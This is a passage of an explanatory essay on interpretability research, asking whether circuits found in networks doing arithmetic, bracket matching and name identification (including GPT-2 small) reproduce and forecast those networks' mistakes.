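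The larger networks label each column 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U, for uncertain, if its digits add up to 9. They combine these labels from left to right, replacing a U with the next label. For 445 + 555 the labels are U, U and 1, so the carry into the thousands column is 1 and the answer is correct.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks to add, subtract or do both, most of them with extra examples of the hard cases. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Twenty-seven of those 29 could add, and an automated search found the same set of components in all 27. As before, the researchers worked out the algorithm only after they had seen which questions early networks failed and added those questions to the training data.

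We can still test an explanation of a network that makes almost no mistakes by using it to predict what happens when we interfere with the network. Quirke and colleagues swapped in activity from a question with a different deciding carry, and exactly the answer digits that depended on that carry changed. In one network that also subtracts, replacing the activity of a group of heads changed the answer digit every time, but replacing the activity of any single head had almost no effect. Someone who tested the heads only one at a time would have wrongly predicted that the network could do without them. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models, which add by other means, share this algorithm.

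### Opposite points on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do modular addition with *p* = 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks they analysed most closely answer all 3,481 possible pairs correctly.

These networks store each number *a* as a point on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. The frequency *k* is how many times the points go around the circle as *a* runs from 0 to 58. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to add with such a circle.

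**The Clock algorithm**, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network, adds the two angles. It scores each possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

which is largest when *c* is the right answer. Adding the angles requires multiplying coordinates, and attention makes that possible.

**The Pizza algorithm** appears in networks with fixed attention, which can only average the two points. Since

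cos *A* + cos *B* = 2 cos((*A* − *B*)/2) cos((*A* + *B*)/2),

and a similar identity holds for sines, the midpoint lies on the line at the average of the two angles, at a distance of |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| from the centre. The MLP doubles the midpoint's angle to recover *a* + *b*, and the score of *c* is

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10, so the midpoint alone isn't enough to distinguish the pairs.

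With 59 numbers no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close. For *k* = 1 and *a* − *b* = 29, the first factor is 0.027. For *k* = 2 and the same pair, it is 0.999. The strongest rival answer is one step away on the circle, so the margin from a single frequency is

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · (1 − cos(2π/59)).

This is 0.0057 at best, and 0.00015 for the near-opposite pair.

The formula predicts which pairs a small disturbance would push over the boundary first, and which would fail if someone damaged the network. It predicts no errors otherwise, because the margin is never negative. These predictions are weaker than those for the addition network, where the algorithm itself gives wrong answers.

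### Removing the other circles

Zhong and colleagues' main Pizza network relies on three circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The following values show the first factor at the differences that make each circle weakest. They are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| *a* − *b* | *k* = 17 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or 33 | 0.027 | 0.530 | 0.339 |
| 10 or 49 | 0.931 | 0.027 | 0.133 |
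| 2 or 57 | 0.237 | 0.949 | 0.027 |

Wherever one circle is nearly useless, at least one other still works reasonably well. Removing the others should therefore expose its weak pairs.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell as predicted, to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. In a network that uses the Clock algorithm, accuracy after the same operation did not depend on *a* − *b*, and three circles were enough for 100%.

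With only one circle left, the Clock network's scores varied with *a* + *b*, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network's last step is imperfect and that other circles normally hide this.

The Pizza formula also can't predict how far accuracy should fall, because that depends on how much disturbance the rest of the network adds. One measured accuracy could provide the missing information. If the network failed wherever the formula's first factor dropped below a fixed level, an accuracy of 32.8% would put that level at about 0.87. The formula could then be used to list the 19 differences, out of 59, at which the network should still be right, and that list would be easy to check pair by pair.

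Zhong and colleagues report an accuracy for all three circles together of 91.4% (about 300 wrong pairs) in one place and 99.7% (about 10) in another. The higher figure seems to come from removing only a set of smaller circles, and the lower one from removing everything except the main three.

### The doubled frequency

Those smaller circles accompany the main ones. Each has double the frequency of its partner, so pairs that are nearly opposite on the main circle are almost neighbours on the smaller one. Its contribution to the score of *c* is proportional to

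−cos(2π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*) · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The first part is close to +1 for near-opposite pairs, where the main circle fails, and negative for pairs that lie close together. If the smaller circle has half the weight of the main one, the combined factor in front of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*) stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, whereas the main circle's factor alone ranges from almost 0 to 1. A Pizza network with this addition would be hard to tell from a Clock network by its scores.

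In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a network with fixed attention, which should use the Pizza algorithm. The Clock formula nevertheless fitted the network's scores better, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. But on the part of the scores that comes from the absolute values in the MLP's computation, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%. The discrepancy came from neurons also responding at double their main frequency. Across 151 networks trained from different random starts, this doubled frequency was the second strongest in about 84% of neurons.

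Yip and colleagues also explain how the MLP doubles the angle, which earlier work had only checked by trying every input. Each neuron has its own angle *φ*, responds when the midpoint lies in roughly the matching direction, and votes for answers according to twice that angle. Adding up many such neurons approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(π*k*(*a* + *b*)/*p* + *φ*)] · cos(2π*kc*/*p* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

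taken over a full circle, in the way that rectangles approximate the area under a curve. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3–5%.

This explanation made it possible to use the weights to prove limits on the approximation error, without running the network on every pair. A limit smaller than the margin would guarantee a correct answer. The proven limits, 48–70%, are more than ten times the actual errors, which makes them much too loose to rule out mistakes on particular inputs.

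It is less certain how much the smaller circles matter in practice. Removing them from Zhong and colleagues' fully trained network lowered accuracy by only 0.3%, but removing one from their partly trained network lowered it from 99.7% to 97.9%. The partly trained network made a few mistakes even before the removal. Checking whether those mistakes fell on near-opposite pairs would test the Pizza account on real errors, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

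### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The algorithm is modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which, for example, you can identify any number below 15 from its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5. Since the modulus, 59, is prime, the networks can only approximate this. A neuron with frequency 15 responds to numbers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, so one that is strongly active at *a* is also active at *a* ± 4. Groups of neurons with different frequencies then narrow down the answer. After the inputs were relabelled, neurons from one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks looked the same as simple periodic ones.

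The shared description may be right about both networks, but it omits the factor that makes removing circles reduce accuracy to zero at certain values of *a* − *b* in one network and not in the other. The difference between Clock and Pizza therefore still matters for predicting the effects of damage.

We also can't work out from the task alone which algorithm a network will use. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger attention favoured the Clock, and that wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Many networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, stored the numbers in circles, so forecasts based on opposite points don't apply to the rest.

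### Fooling a bracket counter

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a mechanism to find inputs that make a network fail. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. One task is to close a list, with "]" for a simple list and "]]" for a list inside another list.

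The circuit they found for this has three steps:

1. A detector becomes active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's activity over all the text so far.
3. Another head compares the average with a threshold and pushes the network towards "]]" if the average is higher.

The algorithm's weakness is that it relies on an average. One opening bracket in 20 tokens and two in 40 both give an average of 0.05, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Gao and colleagues reasoned that the network would wrongly close a very long nested list with a single bracket, and would wrongly close a simple list with a double bracket if unmatched opening brackets came before it.

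Both attacks worked. An unmatched bracket in a code comment led the network to close a simple list with "]]", and lengthening a nested list led it to answer "]". The second attack worked on the whole network as well as the isolated circuit, and the mistakes tracked the decline in the averaged value.

Gao and colleagues used the mechanism to predict which inputs would cause errors and then tested them, which is the order an error forecast requires. Someone might have guessed without looking inside the network that stray brackets in a comment would confuse it, but the effect of length is less obvious. However, the researchers hand-picked the three circuits they studied, out of 20 tasks, because the circuits looked simple.

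The attack with long lists also worked on ordinary transformers of similar ability. The researchers had not traced those networks' circuits for this task, so the networks might also average their brackets, or long lists might just be hard for small networks. Combining the two attacks, which nobody appears to have tried, could help decide between these explanations. If a network averages, adding unmatched brackets before an overlong nested list should raise the average above the threshold again and restore the right answer, whereas the extra brackets should not help if length itself is the problem.

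## Do circuits found in language models reproduce the models' mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues tested published and automatically discovered circuits and found that many closely reproduced the model's right answers but missed most of its errors. But for one circuit, restoring some missing parts recovered most of the errors, and the researchers could trace how those parts lead the model to the wrong answer.

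### How researchers found the Mary-and-John circuit

Researchers call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification, because John, who is named twice, is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object.

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from GPT-2 small's answer, using a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a Mary-and-John sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they reran the original sentence, but replaced one attention head's output along one route with its output from the altered sentence. If the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank a lot, that route mattered.

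Three heads, called "name movers", directly raise Mary's score by attending to her name and copying it to the output. Four "inhibition heads" steer the name movers away from John. The inhibition heads depend on other heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred. Two "negative name movers" lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these make the model's predictions less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

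They also ablated all the name movers at once and found that the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. An ablated network may therefore reach its answer differently from the intact one, which is a problem for any replay.

### What the usual score leaves out

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's average performance it preserves. On average, GPT-2 small scores the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The circuit's average gap differs from the model's by 0.46, or 13%, so its faithfulness is 87%.

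An average like this contains almost no information about errors. Suppose a circuit was tested on 100,000 prompts and matched GPT-2 small's gap exactly on all but the 884 that the model gets wrong, where the circuit's gap was +0.5 instead of the model's −0.5. The circuit would reproduce none of the model's errors, but its average gap would differ from the model's by only 0.009, or a quarter of one percent.

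Wang and colleagues knew that their circuit was incomplete. If a circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. The circuit passed this test when they removed heads at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 87% of the original gap.

### Nearly all the successes, few of the errors

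Zhang and colleagues compared this manual circuit with circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes a connection if this barely changes the model's output. EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. In this study, all three selected circuits to match the model's probabilities over every possible next word, so the selection criterion did not favor the right answer.

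The table gives the results under mean ablation. Normalised faithfulness is 0 if the average gap equals the gap with everything ablated, and 1 if it equals the full model's. The last two columns convert the agreement rates into error forecasts for the 100,000 test prompts.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Prompts marked as errors | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
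| Manual, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | about 630 | about 134 (21%) |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | about 2,780 | about 104 (4%) |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | about 1,260 | about 369 (29%) |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | about 1,790 | about 101 (6%) |

The manual circuit's forecast is far better than picking prompts at random, which would find an error 0.9% of the time, but it misses 750 of the 884 errors. Edge Pruning's faithfulness of 1.49 means its circuit favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does, so the circuit's low agreement with the model on errors is not surprising.

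Zhang and colleagues also tested docstring completion, in which a four-layer transformer with no MLPs is given a Python function and predicts which argument the docstring should describe next. There are 14 candidate answers, and the model was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts.

Six more settings came from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Five use multiple-choice science questions with Llama, Gemma or Qwen models, and the sixth uses subtraction with Llama-3.1 8B. Circuits for the science questions also tended to reproduce right answers more reliably than wrong ones, although the difference varied with the model and circuit size.

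### Why do the circuits miss errors?

Circuits may reproduce mistakes less well than right answers partly because errors are rare. The model was wrong on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the automated circuits for the Mary-and-John task, so those errors could have had almost no effect on the search. But the gap also appeared on the harder science questions, where Gemma was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of Gemma's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

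In a separate experiment with ACDC on the Mary-and-John task, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of errors in the search to half the total. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because right answers are much more common than errors, this makes the forecast worse. At these rates, precision on the 100,000 test prompts would fall from about 6% to 3.5%.

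Circuits reproduce errors less often than correct answers partly because the model's top two scores tend to be close when it makes an error, so a small disturbance can change its answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer that had nearly the same gap between the top two scores. For Llama on the harder science questions, with 2% of connections kept, the circuit agreed with the full model on 80.0% of all correct answers, 46.7% of the matched correct answers, and 54.9% of errors. In this case, the circuit reproduced errors more often than the matched correct answers.

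On the Mary-and-John task, narrow margins explain much less. Among prompts that were equally close calls for the model, the manual circuit chose the wrong name 14.8% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.1% of the time when the model was right. The circuit therefore carries some information about errors beyond the size of the margin, but not much.

The matching also limits the precision of the simpler forecast, which marks the prompts with the narrowest gaps. Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers. A cut-off wide enough to catch nearly all the errors would therefore also mark at least about 800 correct answers, so its precision would be about 50% at best.

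### The effect of the ablation method

The agreement rates also depend on what replaces the activity outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that small, reasonable changes in method can greatly alter faithfulness scores, including those of the Mary-and-John and docstring circuits.

The manual circuit's 26 heads give very different forecasts under three ablation methods. With resample ablation instead of mean ablation, error agreement rises from 15.2% to 40.6%, but correct agreement falls to 91.2%. The circuit would then mark about 9,100 prompts, of which about 360 would be real errors, a precision of 4%. Optimal ablation replaces each missing component with a constant chosen to keep the circuit's output as close to the model's as possible. With this method, error agreement is only 10.0%, but correct agreement is so close to 100% that about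 half the marked prompts, or more, should be real errors.

In a follow-up, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether faithfulness scores at least rank circuits correctly. They compared pairs of equally large circuits for four language-model tasks. The circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better score on the usual faithfulness measure in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. For three of the tasks, reproducing the model's behaviour meant matching its own answers, including its mistakes.

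Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the altered signals that the remaining components receive. They selected 100 persistent misrankings and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the intact model's signals. This suggests that a circuit can score well because it suits the replacement signals rather than because it does what the model does. However, they measure behaviour by overall agreement, so even their better circuit might miss most of the model's errors when those errors are rare.

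### A circuit that reproduces errors better than successes

One exception is a 500-connection docstring circuit found by EAP-IG, which reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers under mean ablation. A search can evidently find a circuit that reproduces both at similar rates.

However, the circuit disagrees with the model on about a third of the prompts. If we predicted that the model would be wrong wherever the circuit is, 53–61% of those predictions would be correct, depending on how often the two give different wrong answers, compared with the model's error rate of 35% across all prompts.

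The manual docstring circuit shows that the difference between correct agreement and error agreement can mislead on its own. Switching from mean to resample ablation reduces this difference from 41.3 points to 8.2, mostly because correct agreement drops from 77.1% to 47.2%. Error agreement rises only from 35.8% to 38.9%.

### Restoring 63 missing outputs

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the manual Mary-and-John circuit. A head can matter at one position in a sentence but not at another, so they considered 3,574 combinations of head and position that the circuit omits. Their search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors and penalised large additions and losses of correct agreement. It selected 63 combinations to add.

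They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and correct agreement fell by 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point they had planned to allow.

The improvement in error agreement depends on which heads are added. Zhang and colleagues tested whether any extra heads would help by making random additions of the same structure, which reached between 17.3% and 41.3% error agreement. A circuit could also catch more errors just by favouring the subject's name more often, so they added a constant to the subject's score in the original circuit, large enough to lower its correct agreement to the extended circuit's level. Error agreement then reached only 20.4%.

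| Circuit | Errors caught, of 225 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original manual circuit | 32 | about 170 | 16% |
| With a constant bias towards the subject | 46 | about 276 | 14% |
| With the 63 additions | 169 | about 276 | 38% |

The extended circuit is much better at catching errors, but it still gives a different answer from GPT-2 small on about 330 of the 26,000 prompts. The rule "name the person mentioned once" gives a different answer from GPT-2 small on only 225.

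### How the word "bone" can change the name

Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions to the original circuit reproduced 137 errors that it had missed. One example is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

How much an attention head attends to each earlier position depends on how well that position's key matches the query computed at the current position. The inhibition heads normally change the name movers' queries so that they match the subject less well. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, here the bone, which changes the inhibition heads' output. The name movers then attend more to the subject and copy the wrong name. When the researchers transferred only this altered inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on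 120 of the 137 prompts.

They tested the object's role by replacing its word with "snack". They left the circuit running on the original sentence and swapped only the information that the restored heads take from the object's position. The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so a large part of the object's influence passes through them.

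This is good evidence about the route, but weaker evidence that particular objects cause errors. The model gets 99% of these prompts right and many of its errors are by small margins, so almost any change of object might restore the right answer. Comparing "snack" with many other replacement words would test this. Zhang and colleagues say they have not identified which feature of the object matters.

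The other missing computation affects keys. Five heads in the first layer alter the model's representation of the correct name, from which later heads compute their keys. As a result, the name movers attend to that name less and the negative name movers attend to it more, and both changes lower its score. Transferring only these altered keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Weak inhibition also seems to explain some mistakes early in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from different points in training. Early on, the models choose the repeated name more than half the time, even while their general ability to predict text improves. Dahiya and Blondin attribute this to the models learning to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated one.

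### From replay to forecast

The extended circuit reproduces errors but doesn't predict them, and running GPT-2 small itself would be easier. Zhang and colleagues also chose the additions with the help of 640 known errors. Tests on new prompts show that the result isn't a fluke, but the 63 additions don't describe which sentences are likely to cause errors.

Some object words might weaken inhibition and so make errors more likely. If so, a list of these words made by studying the attention heads would be a region forecast, which anyone could check by counting the model's errors for each word. Nobody appears to have published this test for the choice between two names.

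Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, did find a strong effect of the object, though they scored the task differently. They let GPT-2 small continue each sentence freely and counted anything except the right name as a failure. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts, including 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys". Since GPT-2 small rarely prefers the wrong name, in many of these failures it probably produced some other word, such as "the".

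The forecast "it will fail when the object is the keys" has a precision of 93% and a recall of 69% on those prompts. In four more random samples, the failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75%. But the forecast came from counting failures, without any knowledge of the mechanism.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for a mechanism using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. The feature that best separated failures from successes had the automatic label "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of "key". But removing the feature lowered accuracy on these prompts from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of raising it. In each of the other four samples, a different feature best separated failures from successes. A simple statistical model predicted failures just as well from the raw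 activity as from the top 100 features.

### Where a circuit departs furthest from its model

Another way to test a circuit is to look for the inputs on which it differs most from the model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activity, giving a million cases for each of three tasks. For each case they computed the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's. On the Mary-and-John task it averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64.

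They noticed that the worst cases often involved romantic objects and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit might become active in such contexts. Six of the ten worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation. Like Zhang and colleagues' result, the pattern still suggests that the object matters, even though the three-step account of the circuit doesn't include it.

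GPT-2 small chose the right name by a clear margin in all ten cases, but the circuit's first choice was "them" in eight. So searching for the worst disagreements can find the circuit's false alarms without finding any of the model's errors. The replacement sentences in this test could have different objects and places from the original. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept these the same, the average divergence fell, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

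The circuit for a third task did much better. Given "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 94. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's first choice matched the model's. In most of these cases, the starting year was late, which leaves few valid endings, and the replacement activity came from a prompt with a very early year, which allows almost any ending. The researchers note that someone could have predicted this pattern.

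### Arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B and three other large language models answer questions such as 226 − 68. They concluded that the models rely on many neurons that each follow a rough rule, rather than on a general method or a memorised table. One neuron, for example, raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 when the answer to a subtraction lies in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the inputs, such as whether it is even. Each adds a little to the score of the right answer, 158, and together they usually make it the highest.

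About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the models' performance, and 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B matched a recognisable rule. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on questions where that rule applied by an average of 29 points. Nikankin and colleagues searched for the circuit using only questions that the models answered correctly, so its 96% faithfulness doesn't show how well it reproduces errors.

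They tested two hypotheses about why Llama3-8B sometimes fails. The first was that too few rules apply to some questions. But when they compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more rules applied, on average, to the questions the model got wrong. The second was that the rules add too little to the right answer's score, either because a neuron fails to respond when it should or because it supports that answer only weakly. The rules' total contribution was lower on the questions the model got wrong, but only slightly.

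This compares averages for two groups of results that were already known, so it doesn't forecast errors. It also measures only the support for the right answer, while an error depends on the support for the strongest wrong answer too. The neuron that favours 150–180 raises 157 as much as 158, so it can't help the model choose between them. If the account is right, wrong answers should usually satisfy most of the same rules as the right one, and adding up every neuron's contribution to each candidate should show which one the model will choose. Checking this would be a much stronger test than comparing averages.

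*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) disputes that rules of thumb fully explain how models do arithmetic. It describes separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and reports that intervening on one group changes only the corresponding digit. This would suggest a different pattern of errors, with one digit wrong and the others right, such as 148 or 168 instead of 158. Rules based on ranges and last digits could also produce some of these errors, so a test would need to compare how often each kind of error occurs.

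Two other results show that a model's activity contains information about its arithmetic errors, but neither describes which questions the model will get wrong. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that Llama models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words and as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying those neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected most failures, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may simply carry the right answer, so the repair doesn't explain what went wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained simple detectors on models' activity. These classified answers to three-digit additions as right or wrong with over 90% accuracy, but the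 study didn't identify a mechanism behind the errors.

### Predicting which wrong sums a model will accept

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) came closer to predicting which kinds of input a model will get wrong. In *The Validation Gap*, they gave four small language models worked solutions to sums such as 5 + 8 and asked whether each solution was valid. Some solutions had one wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."

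The circuits for this task relied on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which attend strongly between the result of the sum and the final answer when their digits match. These heads help the model check whether the two written numbers agree, but not whether the sum is correct. The researchers therefore expected the models to have trouble when the same wrong number appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

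Each test gave a model two solutions, one wrong and one right, and the model had to judge both correctly. The mathematics version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B succeeded on 99.0% of pairs when only the result of the sum was wrong, but on 3.4% when the error appeared twice. The standard version fell from 60.5% to 12.4%. Phi-3-Mini, which did best of the four models on repeated errors, fell from 89.5% to 41.0%.

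All four models gave the right result every time when asked to complete the sums themselves, so it wasn't obvious that they would accept 16, though someone might have guessed without looking inside them that a consistent mistake is harder to notice. The mechanism suggests that they accept it because the comparison takes place in the middle layers, before the correct result becomes available in later ones. When the researchers copied activity from layer 22 of the standard Qwen model back into layer 1, its accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 points.

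They also transferred attention patterns from solutions with only one wrong number to six of its consistency heads, multiplying the patterns by 3.1. This greatly improved the model's ability to detect repeated errors, while the same operation on six random heads did not. Because they amplified the patterns, the experiment is clearer evidence that these heads can control the model's verdict than of how much they contribute in ordinary use.

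## Can a model's internals show how it will fail on a new kind of input?

Researchers have mostly tested circuits on questions like the ones they used to find them. A new kind of question is a harder test, because two networks that agree on every familiar question can give opposite answers to an unfamiliar one. Researchers can't then use past performance to predict which network will fail, but they might be able to use the networks' internals.

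Four studies have tried to forecast behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from something the researchers learned on familiar ones.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses. The models could label every familiar string correctly by either counting or tracking the nesting. Under the counting rule, the label is "yes" if a string has equally many opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones, reading from left to right.

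| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | yes | familiar |
| (() | no | no | yes | familiar |
| ))( | no | no | no | familiar |
|)( | yes | no | yes | new |
| )()( | yes | no | no | new |

The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in their random start and in weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero. Each labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 new strings, all of which the counting rule labels "yes" and the nesting rule labels "no". Sixty-six networks labelled every string "yes". Another 28 labelled at least 90% of the strings "no", but only three labelled all of them "no".

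Eighteen networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They answered "yes" if the string began with an opening parenthesis and "no" otherwise, which agrees with the nesting rule about 55% of the time. On familiar strings this shortcut would be right only 75% of the time, so these networks must use a better method there. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Other one-layer networks seemed to pass through the same stage during training and then leave it. Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut is a leftover circuit that training suppressed on familiar strings but not on new ones. Someone who knew only the two intended rules would not have predicted this behaviour.

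### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues measured each head's attention at the end of familiar strings. They call a position a violation if the string up to and including that position has more closing parentheses than opening ones. For example, every position in "))(" is a violation, but only the last position in "())" is.

An attention head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to the other positions. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. Such a head has no obvious use in a counting network, so they expected networks with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule.

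Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head output "no" for more than half of the new strings. Of all the networks that output "no" this often, 68% had a hierarchical head. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned to nest.

A network that labels 60% of the new strings "no" counts as a nesting network. If nesting is the intended rule, the network is wrong about the other 40%, and its attention pattern doesn't show which strings those are.

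Li and colleagues also got better forecasts without looking inside the network. They fitted predictors to 150 networks and tested them on the other 120. The hierarchical-head rule had an AUC of 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of ranking a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. A predictor using five simple attention statistics reached 0.88. One using only depth, width and weight decay reached 0.95, because networks with the same settings often learned the same rule.

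The attention patterns were more useful when the training settings were unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues left out every network with a particular depth and weight decay and then predicted those networks' behaviour, the settings alone gave an AUC of 0.54, little better than guessing. The head rule gave 0.73 and the attention statistics 0.75. This test is probably closer to the situation with a large language model, because there are seldom dozens of similarly trained models that someone has already tested on the new inputs.

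They repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb, "does", is also the main one, so a network gets the same question whether its rule is to move the first auxiliary or the main one to the front. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does", so a network that moves the first auxiliary incorrectly produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

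Here the head used for the forecast attends to the main auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences, and 85% of the networks that did so had the head. The forecast is weaker than these percentages suggest, because they imply that about 53 of all 79 networks, or 67%, mostly moved the main auxiliary. Among the 20 networks without the head, the share was about 40%.

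### A head that suppresses the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues then asked whether the heads in the bracket networks actually produce the nesting behaviour. They found two main types:

- A violation-detecting head always pays more attention to violations.
- A sign-matching head attends to violations if the last symbol is itself a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't.

Both types of head were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. Li and colleagues ablated the attention by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less often, as expected if the heads helped them follow it. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it *more* often. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicts that a network will follow the nesting rule, even though these heads work against it. The pattern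 also appeared when they ablated one head at a time and when they used mean ablation.

However, this result comes from sorting the heads by their behaviour on new strings, while the forecast relies on their behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. So the study shows that a clue can predict a rule without supporting it, but the clues used in the actual forecast were a mixture of helpful and harmful heads.

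In the question-forming networks, ablating the attention heads that predicted behaviour on new sentences changed accuracy on those sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Ablation gave no sign that these heads caused or hindered the behaviour.

Ablation's effect on familiar strings would have been a poor predictor of its effect on new ones. It lowered the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this loss correlated only weakly (0.24) with the change on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that are reliable on familiar strings but not on new ones. They don't know why the sign-matching heads exist. The heads might be a side effect of learning to nest, or might help on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones.

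### Checking whether a model still uses the same mechanism

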